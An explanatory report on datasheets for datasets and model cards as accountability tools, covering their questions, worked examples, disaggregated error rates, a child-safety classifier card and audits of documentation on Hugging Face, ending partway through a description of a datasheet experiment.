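# Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets: Documentation as AI Accountability

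## Why datasets are documented, and how a datasheet is written

In machine learning, a program (the model) learns its behavior from a collection of examples (the dataset). Datasheets and model cards are structured documents that describe datasets and models. A datasheet answers a set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep. A model card briefly describes one trained model's intended uses, test results by group, and limits. Datasheets were first proposed in 2018 and model cards in 2019. By then, researchers and companies routinely built on other people's datasets and models, and they often could not tell how these had been made or for whom the result would fail.

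*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed how large such a failure could be. It tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. This test set was fairly balanced between women and men and between lighter and darker skin. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only an average error rate would not have known about this gap. The usual test sets were little help, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. The vendors' documentation also did not make clear whether "male" and "female" in the output meant biological sex or gender identity.

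Publishing facts like these is transparency, which means making information about a system available to outsiders. Accountability requires more: a developer must answer to someone who can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. A company can describe its training data in full without having to answer to anyone for what is in it. Transparency still matters for accountability, because a regulator with the power to fine the company can do little if it knows nothing about the data.

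In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) hoped to encourage transparency and accountability, but the purposes they spell out are narrower. They want dataset creators to reflect on what they are doing, and dataset users to know enough to choose well. They add that policy makers, consumer advocates, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains may also find a datasheet valuable, but the proposal gives none of these readers a right to demand one.

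### The questions, and when to answer them

The final version of the proposal, from 2021, has 57 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The last question in each group is an open invitation to add comments, and the other 50 each have a specific subject.

| Group | Number | Examples | When to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" | No set time |
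| Composition | 16 | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Read before collecting any data, answer once collection is complete |
| Collection process | 12 | "Were the individuals in question notified about the data collection?" | Read before collecting any data, answer once collection is complete |
| Preprocessing, cleaning, labeling | 4 | "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" | Read before this work starts, answer when it is done |
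| Uses | 6 | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | No set time |
| Distribution | 7 | "How will the dataset be distributed?" | Before passing the dataset to anyone, inside or outside the organization |
| Maintenance | 8 | "Is there an erratum?" "Will the dataset be updated?" | Before passing the dataset to anyone |

Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, in the hope that they will change the process in response to what they notice. A team that reads the question about notifying people at this stage can still decide to notify them, but once it has downloaded a million photographs without doing so, it can only record the omission.

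Many of the questions have several parts. For the one on sampling, the creators first state whether the dataset contains every possible instance or only a sample. If it is a sample, they name the larger set, state whether the sample represents it, and explain how they checked. If it is not representative, they explain why.

Dataset creators skip questions that do not apply. Questions about people come at the end of the composition and collection groups, so a team with rainfall records, for example, can pass over them. "Datasheets for Datasets" interprets "relates to people" broadly, however, and includes any text that people wrote. The paper also expects that creators will sometimes not know an answer, and it treats an incomplete datasheet as better than none.

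### A worked example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions by filling in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. They chose it largely because its makers had documented it unusually well. They had not made the dataset themselves and worked from published sources. The dataset is meant for face matching, which is deciding whether two pictures show the same person, and it had become a standard benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a system that scored 97.35% on it, but its developers had not broken that figure down by race or gender.

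The answers on sampling are the most useful part. Software gathered the pictures from news articles on the web, and a face-detection program picked out the faces. A person then removed false detections and took each name from the photograph's caption. The detector found few faces in profile or seen from above or below, and the news favors certain kinds of people. The subjects are 77.5% male and 83.5% White, and only 1.57% of them are 20 or younger. Anyone planning a system for teenagers can see that this dataset will barely test it. Other researchers produced these percentages years after the dataset came out by having crowd workers label each image. A datasheet from 2007 would have lacked them unless the creators had collected them to answer its question.

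The datasheet states that the people in the pictures did not consent. Its authors reason that the images were already public because these people had appeared in the news. One answer gives "Unknown" for whether they were told about the dataset, while a later answer states that there was no explicit notice. The period of collection and any ethics review are also "Unknown". This dataset was chosen for its good documentation, which suggests that the records for other datasets are even thinner.

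Some of the datasheet's answers deserve skepticism. Asked whether the data is sensitive, with racial origin and biometric data among the examples, the authors reply that nothing in the dataset is confidential because it all came from news stories. But public data can still be sensitive, and a photograph of a face with a name attached looks sensitive by the question's own examples. In the section on uses, the authors see minimal risk of harm but advise against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. They give no reason there, so the reader has to work it out from the answers about composition. The advice also doesn't bind police forces, since the dataset comes with no license, only a request to cite the original paper.

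A summary table also misstates the number of people as 5,649, while the text gives 5,749. Both list 1,680 people with two or more pictures and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749.

### How the form took shape

The questions were revised over about two years. The first public draft, from March 2018, also called for a "datasheet for models" covering pretrained models and the commercial interfaces (APIs) through which companies sell access to them, but left the questions for that document to later work. Model cards took on much of that role a year later.

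That draft ended with a section headed "Legal & Ethical Considerations". When product teams at two large US technology companies tried out the questions, Gebru and colleagues found that teams were less likely to answer the legal and ethical ones when they were grouped together. The researchers deleted the section and moved its contents to the stages where each issue arises, so the questions on consent, for example, are now under collection. They also added the section on uses. The 2018 list included a question about what else a dataset could be good for, but no direct question about tasks it should not be used for.

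Lawyers prompted another change. The draft included the question "Does the dataset comply with the EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)?" Few engineers can answer that, and a written "no" would be awkward for a company to have on file. Later versions replace it with factual questions about whether an ethics board reviewed the collection, whether anyone analyzed the likely impact on the people in the data, and whether there are limits on how long the data may be kept. A reader who knows the law can judge from the answers whether the dataset complies. The change probably gets more answers from creators, but the datasheet no longer requires them to state whether they obeyed the law.

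Questions that invited a bare yes or no were also reworded because of the experience with product teams. Many still open that way ("Is there...", "Does the dataset..."), but a request for a description follows. This makes empty answers visible, though it doesn't prevent them.

The 2018 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" suggested that an interactive survey might save work by generating the datasheet from the creators' answers. Later versions say the process is not meant to be automated at all, because its purpose is to make creators think about what they are making. A program could count the images in a folder of faces, but it would not make anyone wonder why so few of them show children.

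Creators explain in several answers how they validated their labels or sampling, but the form includes no step in which an outsider checks the answers against the files, so readers have to rely on the creators' word. The form's own designers missed the mismatched head count for Labeled Faces in the Wild, and a creator with something to hide could give much more misleading answers.

### Where the electronics analogy breaks down

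The term "datasheet" comes from electronics, where even the simplest component has one listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. However, a component's datasheet gets its authority from two things that a dataset's datasheet lacks.

Datasets lack the shared methods of measurement that electronic components have. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body whose work the 2018 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" cites, publishes methods for testing components, including one for measuring the electrical noise that a resistor generates. If two manufacturers follow the method, an engineer can compare their figures and another laboratory can repeat the test. No such method exists for deciding whether a set of photographs is "representative". Gebru and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the right specification depends on the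 use. Two face datasets of the same kind may therefore need different specifications, and a model meant to recognize people from around the world needs faces from around the world. They expected agreement on a common format to come slowly, perhaps field by field.

Buyers also hold component makers accountable, in a modest commercial way. According to the 2018 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets," a hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, so a maker who doesn't provide one loses the sale. People who train models had no habit of requiring datasheets, and the creators of the many datasets that are free to download have no sale to lose.

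Documentation helps only if people read it. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found 35 uses of German Credit, an old dataset about loan applicants. Many researchers use it to test whether an algorithm treats men and women alike, but they overlooked existing documentation showing that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the accumulation of both information that nobody wrote down and information that exists but never reaches the people who need it. A datasheet addresses the first problem, but it helps with the second only if it is distributed with the data.

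### Costs, and when another form suits better

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time and that organizations have to change their routines and incentives to make room for them. The 2018 draft adds that details in a datasheet may expose an organization to legal or public-relations trouble or reveal trade secrets, and that some organizations will hold a datasheet back until it is perfect. People who collect scraped data often have no way to go back and ask for consent or demographic details. Even creators who could collect demographic details may have privacy reasons not to, though many biases can't be seen without those details. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version of a dataset that changes occasionally, but they have no real solution for data that changes constantly.

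They reply that a datasheet saves creators from answering the same questions one by one, that small organizations can use it to stand out as more open than large ones, and that writing it takes little work compared with preparing a dataset for release. This is plausible for a team documenting its own data while it still remembers what it did. But they give no measurements of the time involved, and the experience of Fabris and colleagues suggests that the work is substantial for anyone documenting old data. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets for only the three most popular datasets in their survey and judged that the method would not scale. For all 226 datasets, they wrote "data briefs", short entries on purpose, features, labeling and intended task.

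For language data, Bender and Friedman proposed another format in 2018, the data statement, which records the variety of language and the demographics of the speakers. Gebru and colleagues suggest that a team can also include questions about these details in an ordinary datasheet.

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Holland and colleagues proposed in the same year, is quantitative. It shows how the values of each variable are distributed and how variables occur together. It works best for tables of numbers and categories, and includes little about matters such as consent unless its makers add questions. They did this in a later version, taking some of the questions from datasheets.

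Google's data cards are similar to datasheets but less detailed. The company released one with Open Images, its large collection of labeled photographs. Data cards are useful when most readers want a quick summary before deciding whether to look further.

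## How a model card is written, with test results by group

Developers have to test a trained model to find out how often it gets older faces wrong, even if a datasheet shows that the dataset contains few of them. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish the results of such tests in a model card, a record of one or two pages that accompanies the model. Timnit Gebru worked on both model cards and datasheets, and the team intended the cards to complement datasheets.

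Reporting results by group had a precedent in medicine. Drug trials that enrolled only men had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required trial results to be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. No agency required developers to write model cards.

### Model details and intended use

The card has nine sections. In the first, model details, the writer records who built the model and when, its version, type and license, and where to send questions. Models change, so a test result is of little use to someone who doesn't know which version it concerns. Mitchell and colleagues don't ask companies to reveal private information or proprietary training methods in this section.

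The second section, on intended use, names the tasks and users the developer had in mind. It also lists out-of-scope uses, for which the developer considers the model unsuited. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. They want the writer to consider what a reader might confuse the model with and where people might be tempted to try it. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A user can check whether a text meets that limit, which would not be possible with an entry such as "not for harmful purposes." As with a datasheet, these entries aren't binding unless a license or contract backs them.

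### Factors

Factors are things that might change how well the model works, including groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the environment. For example, a face detector may do worse on people with darker skin, with a cheap camera, or in dim light.

The card has separate entries for relevant factors, which the developers expect to matter, and evaluation factors, which they tested. If the lists differ, the developers explain why. This is one of the most useful prompts on the card because developers have to list what they did not test.

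Mitchell and colleagues also ask for intersectional results, which cover combined groups such as older men. To show why, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men, so separate figures for women and for Black people would have looked fine even if the company discriminated against Black women.

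Someone has to assign people to these groups, and a photograph doesn't show how a person identifies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves, or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them. They also advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they can responsibly infer.

### Metrics and the decision threshold

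Mitchell and colleagues recommend four error rates for a model that answers yes or no. Suppose a detector decides whether a face is smiling. A true positive (TP) is a smile it finds, and a false negative (FN) is a smile it misses. A false positive (FP) is an unsmiling face it reports as smiling, and a true negative (TN) is an unsmiling face it reports as unsmiling.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning for the smile detector |
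|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP/(FP+TN) | Share of unsmiling faces that it reports as smiling |
| False negative rate | FN/(FN+TP) | Share of smiling faces that it misses |
| False discovery rate | FP/(FP+TP) | Share of reported smiles that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN/(FN+TN) | Share of "not smiling" answers that are wrong |

Different people care about different error rates. The operator of a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people under surveillance may want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all four rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. The choice of rates also affects which definition of fairness applies. Equality of opportunity, a common definition, requires equal false negative rates across groups. Equality of odds is stricter and also requires equal false positive rates.

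Many such models produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Error rates mean little without the threshold, so the card should state it and explain why the developer chose it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a digital card include a slider so readers can see the rates at other thresholds.

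### Evaluation data and training data

The fifth section describes the test data, why the developer chose it and how they prepared it. Mitchell and colleagues want the data to include public datasets, so that other people can run the same test, and hard cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace where the staff are much alike, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people who may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

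The sixth section covers training data, and developers can withhold more here than in any other section. Ideally it would be as detailed as the section on test data, but Mitchell and colleagues accept basic details, such as how the data is distributed over groups, when the data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. This concession probably made the form acceptable to companies, but it also means that readers often can't trace a bad result to its cause.

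### A worked example of results by group

The seventh section, quantitative analyses, contains the disaggregated evaluation, which gives results for each group or condition, then for combinations of them, with confidence intervals where possible. In an invented example, a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 faces, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Half the faces in each group are smiling.

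| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Overall error | False positive rate | False negative rate | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 430 | 20 | 20 | 430 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Group B | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| Everyone | 475 | 25 | 40 | 460 | 6.5% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

The error rate for group B is 25%, and most of those errors are faces wrongly labeled as smiling. The overall error rate is only 6.5% because nine in ten faces come from group A.

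Only 50 of the faces in group B are not smiling, and the group's false positive rate is calculated from those alone. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of faces used to calculate it. With p = 0.4 and n = 50, the interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The same formula gives group A an interval of about 3% to 6%. These intervals are so far apart that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the difference between the two groups' rates.

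Group B's missed-smile rate of 10% is more than twice group A's, but it is based on only five missed smiles, and its interval runs from about 2% to 18%. This is too uncertain to show whether the detector really misses more smiles in group B. Dividing the group by combinations of traits makes the intervals wider still. If the developer split group B evenly into four by age and sex, each part would have about 12 unsmiling faces, and a 40% rate would have an interval of roughly 12% to 68%. Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many faces.

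Under ethical considerations, the second-to-last section, the writer records any sensitive data, any use in decisions about health or safety, and who might be harmed. The writer should also record any risk the developers considered but whose size they couldn't determine. In the last section, caveats and recommendations, the writer should give advice based on the test results. For the invented card, this section might read: "The detector reported smiles on 20 of 50 unsmiling faces from group B (40%, 95% interval 26% to 54%), compared with 20 of 450 from group A. Do not use it on group B where a false smile would matter. We do not know whether it misses more smiles in group B. Test it on at least 200 unsmiling faces from that group before relying on it."

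### The two original example cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a real smile detector, which they trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The card's intended uses include fun applications and help for blind people. It rules out detecting emotion, because the people who labeled the photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

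The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, which means many of the smiles the detector reported on older men were not smiles. A rate can be higher for a group because the model raises more false alarms in it or because fewer people in it smile, and a reader needs the false positive rate to tell which. The card gives all four rates. Men overall also had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector suits tasks like picking out "fun moments" from a set of photographs better than tasks where the absence of a smile matters.

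The model could not be tested by skin type because CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used for the test, has no labels for it. *Gender Shades* had just shown how much skin type can matter for face analysis, and the card lists it as a relevant factor that the evaluation leaves out. The training photographs also came from CelebA, so the results may not hold for ordinary people's snapshots.

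The other card covers a model from Perspective API, a service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Testers put identity terms such as "gay" into toxic and harmless template sentences, then measured how well the scores separated the two for each term. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did better after Perspective's team worked on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have exposed the bias earlier. That is plausible, though users of version 1 found the bias without one. Template sentences also cover only a narrow range of what people write, a limitation stated in the card.

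In Mitchell and colleagues' own example card for a toxicity classifier, the training data entry begins with "Proprietary". The entry names Wikipedia and the *New York Times* as sources of comments and defines "toxic", but it omits the distribution over groups, which they ask for as a minimum.

### A card for a child-safety classifier

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms can recognize known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier for new ones. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that buyers of such tools couldn't find out which detection method a vendor used. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new images. With so few on the market, vendors had felt little competitive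 pressure to publish, and none wanted to be first with imperfect numbers.

OpenAI's card has sections on architecture, data, intended uses and known limitations, as well as results by age, race and sex. Margaret Mitchell and four co-authors reviewed it a week later. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. This is a false negative rate of about 39%, against 10% to 16%. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

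The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and notes that OpenAI had not tested video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes open-source safety software, also points to the card's explanation of why precision can be very different in real use. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. For example, in the test of the invented smile detector, half of group B was smiling and 31% of the reported smiles were wrong. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 group B faces smile in real use. The detector finds 45 of those smiles but also reports smiles on 380 of the 950 unsmiling faces, so 89% of its reported smiles are wrong, even though its false positive and false negative rates haven't changed. A platform that planned its human review from the test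 set's precision could have far too few reviewers.

Headline figures are harder to use without such explanations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. One partner reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, and another that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children. These two percentages are not comparable, because the first is precision and the second is the share of cases found.

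Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the card lets people set thresholds sensibly, decide when a human should look, and direct research at the weak spots. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that other developers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are fairer. They expect OpenAI to investigate the causes of the disparity and demonstrate improvement, though the card gives nobody the power to make it do so. Co-author Camille François is the founding president of ROOST, which connected its software to the classifier at launch, so the paper's enthusiasm deserves some skepticism. The detection rates are credible without that enthusiasm because they reflect badly on OpenAI.

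Publishing a model's weaknesses could help offenders evade detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should have several layers of defense. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but some details may still be unsafe to publish.

### Why a card needs outside checks

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its makers' honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. A card can mislead even if every number in it is correct. For example, the maker of the invented smile detector could report only the 93.5% accuracy and leave out group B.

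They therefore want the card to be used alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. Outsiders can't download test sets of abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children hold a secure test set. Developers would submit their models and get back results by group, without seeing the images. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, according to ROOST.

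### General-purpose models

Results by group are easiest to define when a model does one thing. The smile detector receives one face at a time, each face belongs to a group, and each answer is right or wrong. Results are harder to define for a general-purpose language model, which answers questions, writes code and drafts letters. The relevant group might be the people who type the requests or the people the text describes, and the model might treat one fairly and the other badly. If it writes a weaker job reference for a woman than for an equally good man, none of the four error rates will measure the difference, and someone must first decide what "weaker" means and how to score it.

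The factors also depend on how the model is used. Dialect matters for marking essays, and age may matter for medical advice. A developer who doesn't know what customers will do with the model can't list every relevant factor, let alone test all the combinations.

Developers can also break results down by type of harm, as OpenAI does in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a general-purpose image generator. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two models, a forbidden image got past the safeguards for 1.09% of prompts overall, 0.52% of those in the sexual category and 2.86% of those involving wrongdoing. The card has no results by group of people, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards protect women from sexual deepfakes as well as they protect men.

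A partial solution is to compare groups on one task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card for speech recognition could compare the share of words the system gets wrong for different groups of speakers. The result holds only for that task. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model knows its own task and users, so it is often better placed than the model's developer to run such a test.

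### Documenting services and systems that keep learning

Customers often buy a service that contains several models. A photo service might use one model to find faces and another to detect smiles. If the first misses many faces from one group, the second never receives them, and a card for the smile detector alone won't show the problem. To address this, *FactSheets* (2018), by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, proposes a document for the whole AI service. In it, the supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and the origins of its data and models. The idea comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a given standard. Such a declaration is stronger than a description because a customer can hold the supplier to it, but it requires an agreed standard, and AI services had few.

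Other systems keep changing after release. A recommender that learns from every click may behave differently next month, so launch-day test results go out of date. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert and colleagues proposed a document for systems that learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. The designers record what they chose to reward and why, how they expect the system to affect the people around it, and what they will monitor. They update the report as the system changes. If a video site rewards viewing time, for instance, its designers would write down why they think viewing time reflects what viewers want, and revisit that assumption once they see how viewers respond.

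## What published cards contain, and whether they change anything

Google, Nvidia and Salesforce adopted model cards early for some of their public models. Most cards, however, are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a trained model. The site displays each model's README, a text file describing the project, under the label "Model Card". When Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) studied Hugging Face for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, the site did not check the content or structure of these files, so even two lines of installation instructions would have appeared as a model card.

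The sections on bias, risks and limitations in Hugging Face's model card template are still optional, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The site hosted 74,970 models in October 2022, and Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Only 97,940 of those had more than 100 downloads, so figures for the whole site mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses.

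### The first audits

The simplest way to check a card is to see which sections it has. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) did this by computer in *What's documented in AI* for every model on Hugging Face in October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models, or 42.8%, although the paper's main text gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

| | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
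|---|---|---|
| Training section | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations section | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation section | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact section | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, and few described how well it worked. Liang and colleagues detected results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These were mostly averages over a whole test set, so cards very rarely included the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to focus on.

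The program recognized sections by keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. Keyword matching can cover tens of thousands of cards, but it can't show whether a section is any good or whether a person wrote it. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 contained standard text that model-building tools had inserted automatically.

For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues read 378 model cards from July 2022 and compared the headings with the content. In 31% of the cards, the heading for intended use had nothing under it, and in 21.6% the text under "Model Details" didn't match the heading. Only 0.3% of the cards, about one card, had any proper content on ethical considerations.

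Bhat and colleagues turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 documents: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 company cards, and 30 GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents gave an answer. Of the documents, 32% named situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support what they wrote about ethics.

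Company cards and the GitHub cards were fuller than those on Hugging Face. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much as the READMEs that didn't mention model cards, which suggests that the label alone had very little effect. Developers on GitHub had chosen to write a model card, whereas Hugging Face applied the label regardless of what developers wanted.

The questions test whether a topic comes up, not how well the developer covers it. Bhat and colleagues had tried to grade quality too, but their raters disagreed too often. One card described the inputs its model expects with little more than the phrase "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used language model). Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, gives the exact image size and lists problems with targets smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark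 scenes. A yes-or-no question about inputs can't distinguish between these two cards. The method can also be too harsh. Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarizing it, and the raters generally didn't follow such links, so some of the information counted as missing was available in the papers.

### Do popular models have better cards?

Liang and colleagues found much fuller cards among the most-downloaded models, while Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between more and less popular ones. The results are compatible because the studies compared different groups. Liang and colleagues compared cards for the top 100 models with all cards on the site. Bhat and colleagues drew their Hugging Face sample only from models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and compared 20 cards from the top 100 with 30 from the next 270. All of these models were popular,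 and samples this small would reveal only a very large difference.

Later work fits this explanation. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the most popular 10% of 66,909 models had longer cards than the bottom 80%, with more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of words about safety and governance in a card. That number was more closely related to which company had made the model. Meta's and Google's cards contained many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

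The two studies also counted different things. Code examples help people run a model, but a card can include many of them without mentioning any of the model's weaknesses. The link with popularity also does not show that long cards attract users, since a well-funded lab may be better at both training models and writing about them.

### Dataset cards

Dataset cards, Hugging Face's documentation pages for datasets, were even less common. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found cards for only 28.48% of 6,758 datasets in July 2022, compared with 39.62% of models. They then read 321 of the dataset cards. Many entries were empty, though a program that checked only for headings would have counted every card as complete, because all of them had the standard main headings. About two thirds of the entries describing the dataset and its structure had content, but only 17% of those on how it was created and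 9% of those on what to consider before using it did.

The cards often lacked the information that makes a datasheet most useful. Only 18% identified who had produced the source data, and 12% who had labeled it. Just 41% gave licensing information, which a company needs before it can safely use a dataset.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. Very few had more than half of the expected information. Hugging Face had the highest average, though the differences between repositories were small.

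### Cards in 2025 and 2026

Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and 75.2% of the 500 had safety-specific fields. Cards for 256 models contained keywords about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, while 183 had keywords about harmful bias, which was the main worry when Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards.

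Many of these safety passages are of little practical use. A typical one says that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how this was tested or what made the model fail. To distinguish detailed coverage from brief mentions, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, sorted each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards into "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Around 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses, but often superficially. The 60% for out-of-scope uses is nearly double the 32% that Bhat and colleagues found, but the samples differ too much to treat this as a measured improvement.

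Mamirov and colleagues also counted 947 different section names in the 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. This makes it hard for readers to compare the same information across two models, and even harder to extract it with software. Erfan and colleagues encountered this problem when they generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, licenses and documentation, for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The basic identifying fields were always complete, but those for limitations and responsible use were sparse or empty. Some of the missing information may well be in the cards, in prose that the software couldn't sort into fields.

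Few developers back up their warnings with rules. Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy, a document listing forbidden uses, for only 21.2% of the 500 models. Another 61.4% came under permissive open-source licenses such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow people to use the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that such a license can override a use policy published beside it. A developer can therefore write "not for medical diagnosis" in the card but release the model under a license that lets a hospital use it for diagnosis.

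### Tests of whether documentation has any effect

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on model cards. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes, not counting time to run any new tests. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

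Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches. In the first, with 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% for the controls. In the second, with 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because the batches went up only a week apart and Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each of them. The controls should also have accounted for a general holiday slump. Because only the smaller batch showed an increase over the controls, the experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

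An accurate card should deter some people from downloading a model that fails at what they need, so more downloads aren't necessarily a good sign.

Two other experiments come closer to testing whether the documents make people think, which is their purpose. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the standard card sections next to the code, with a description of what belongs in each, and flags any that are still empty when the user exports the card. Sixteen people worked on a model and its flawed card for about 40 minutes. Three of the eight with DocML added ethical considerations, compared with none of the eight without it.

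This result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. The tool also didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, and nobody fixed all of them. The DocML group made nine of 24 possible corrections, and the other group ten.

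In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested datasheets in an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers. She gave them a fictional assignment from a jewelry chain that wanted to recognize repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior" on camera. They received 171 photographs and planned their approach aloud for about 25 minutes. Eleven, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which disclosed that the people pictured were mostly White and male and had not necessarily agreed to the use of the data.

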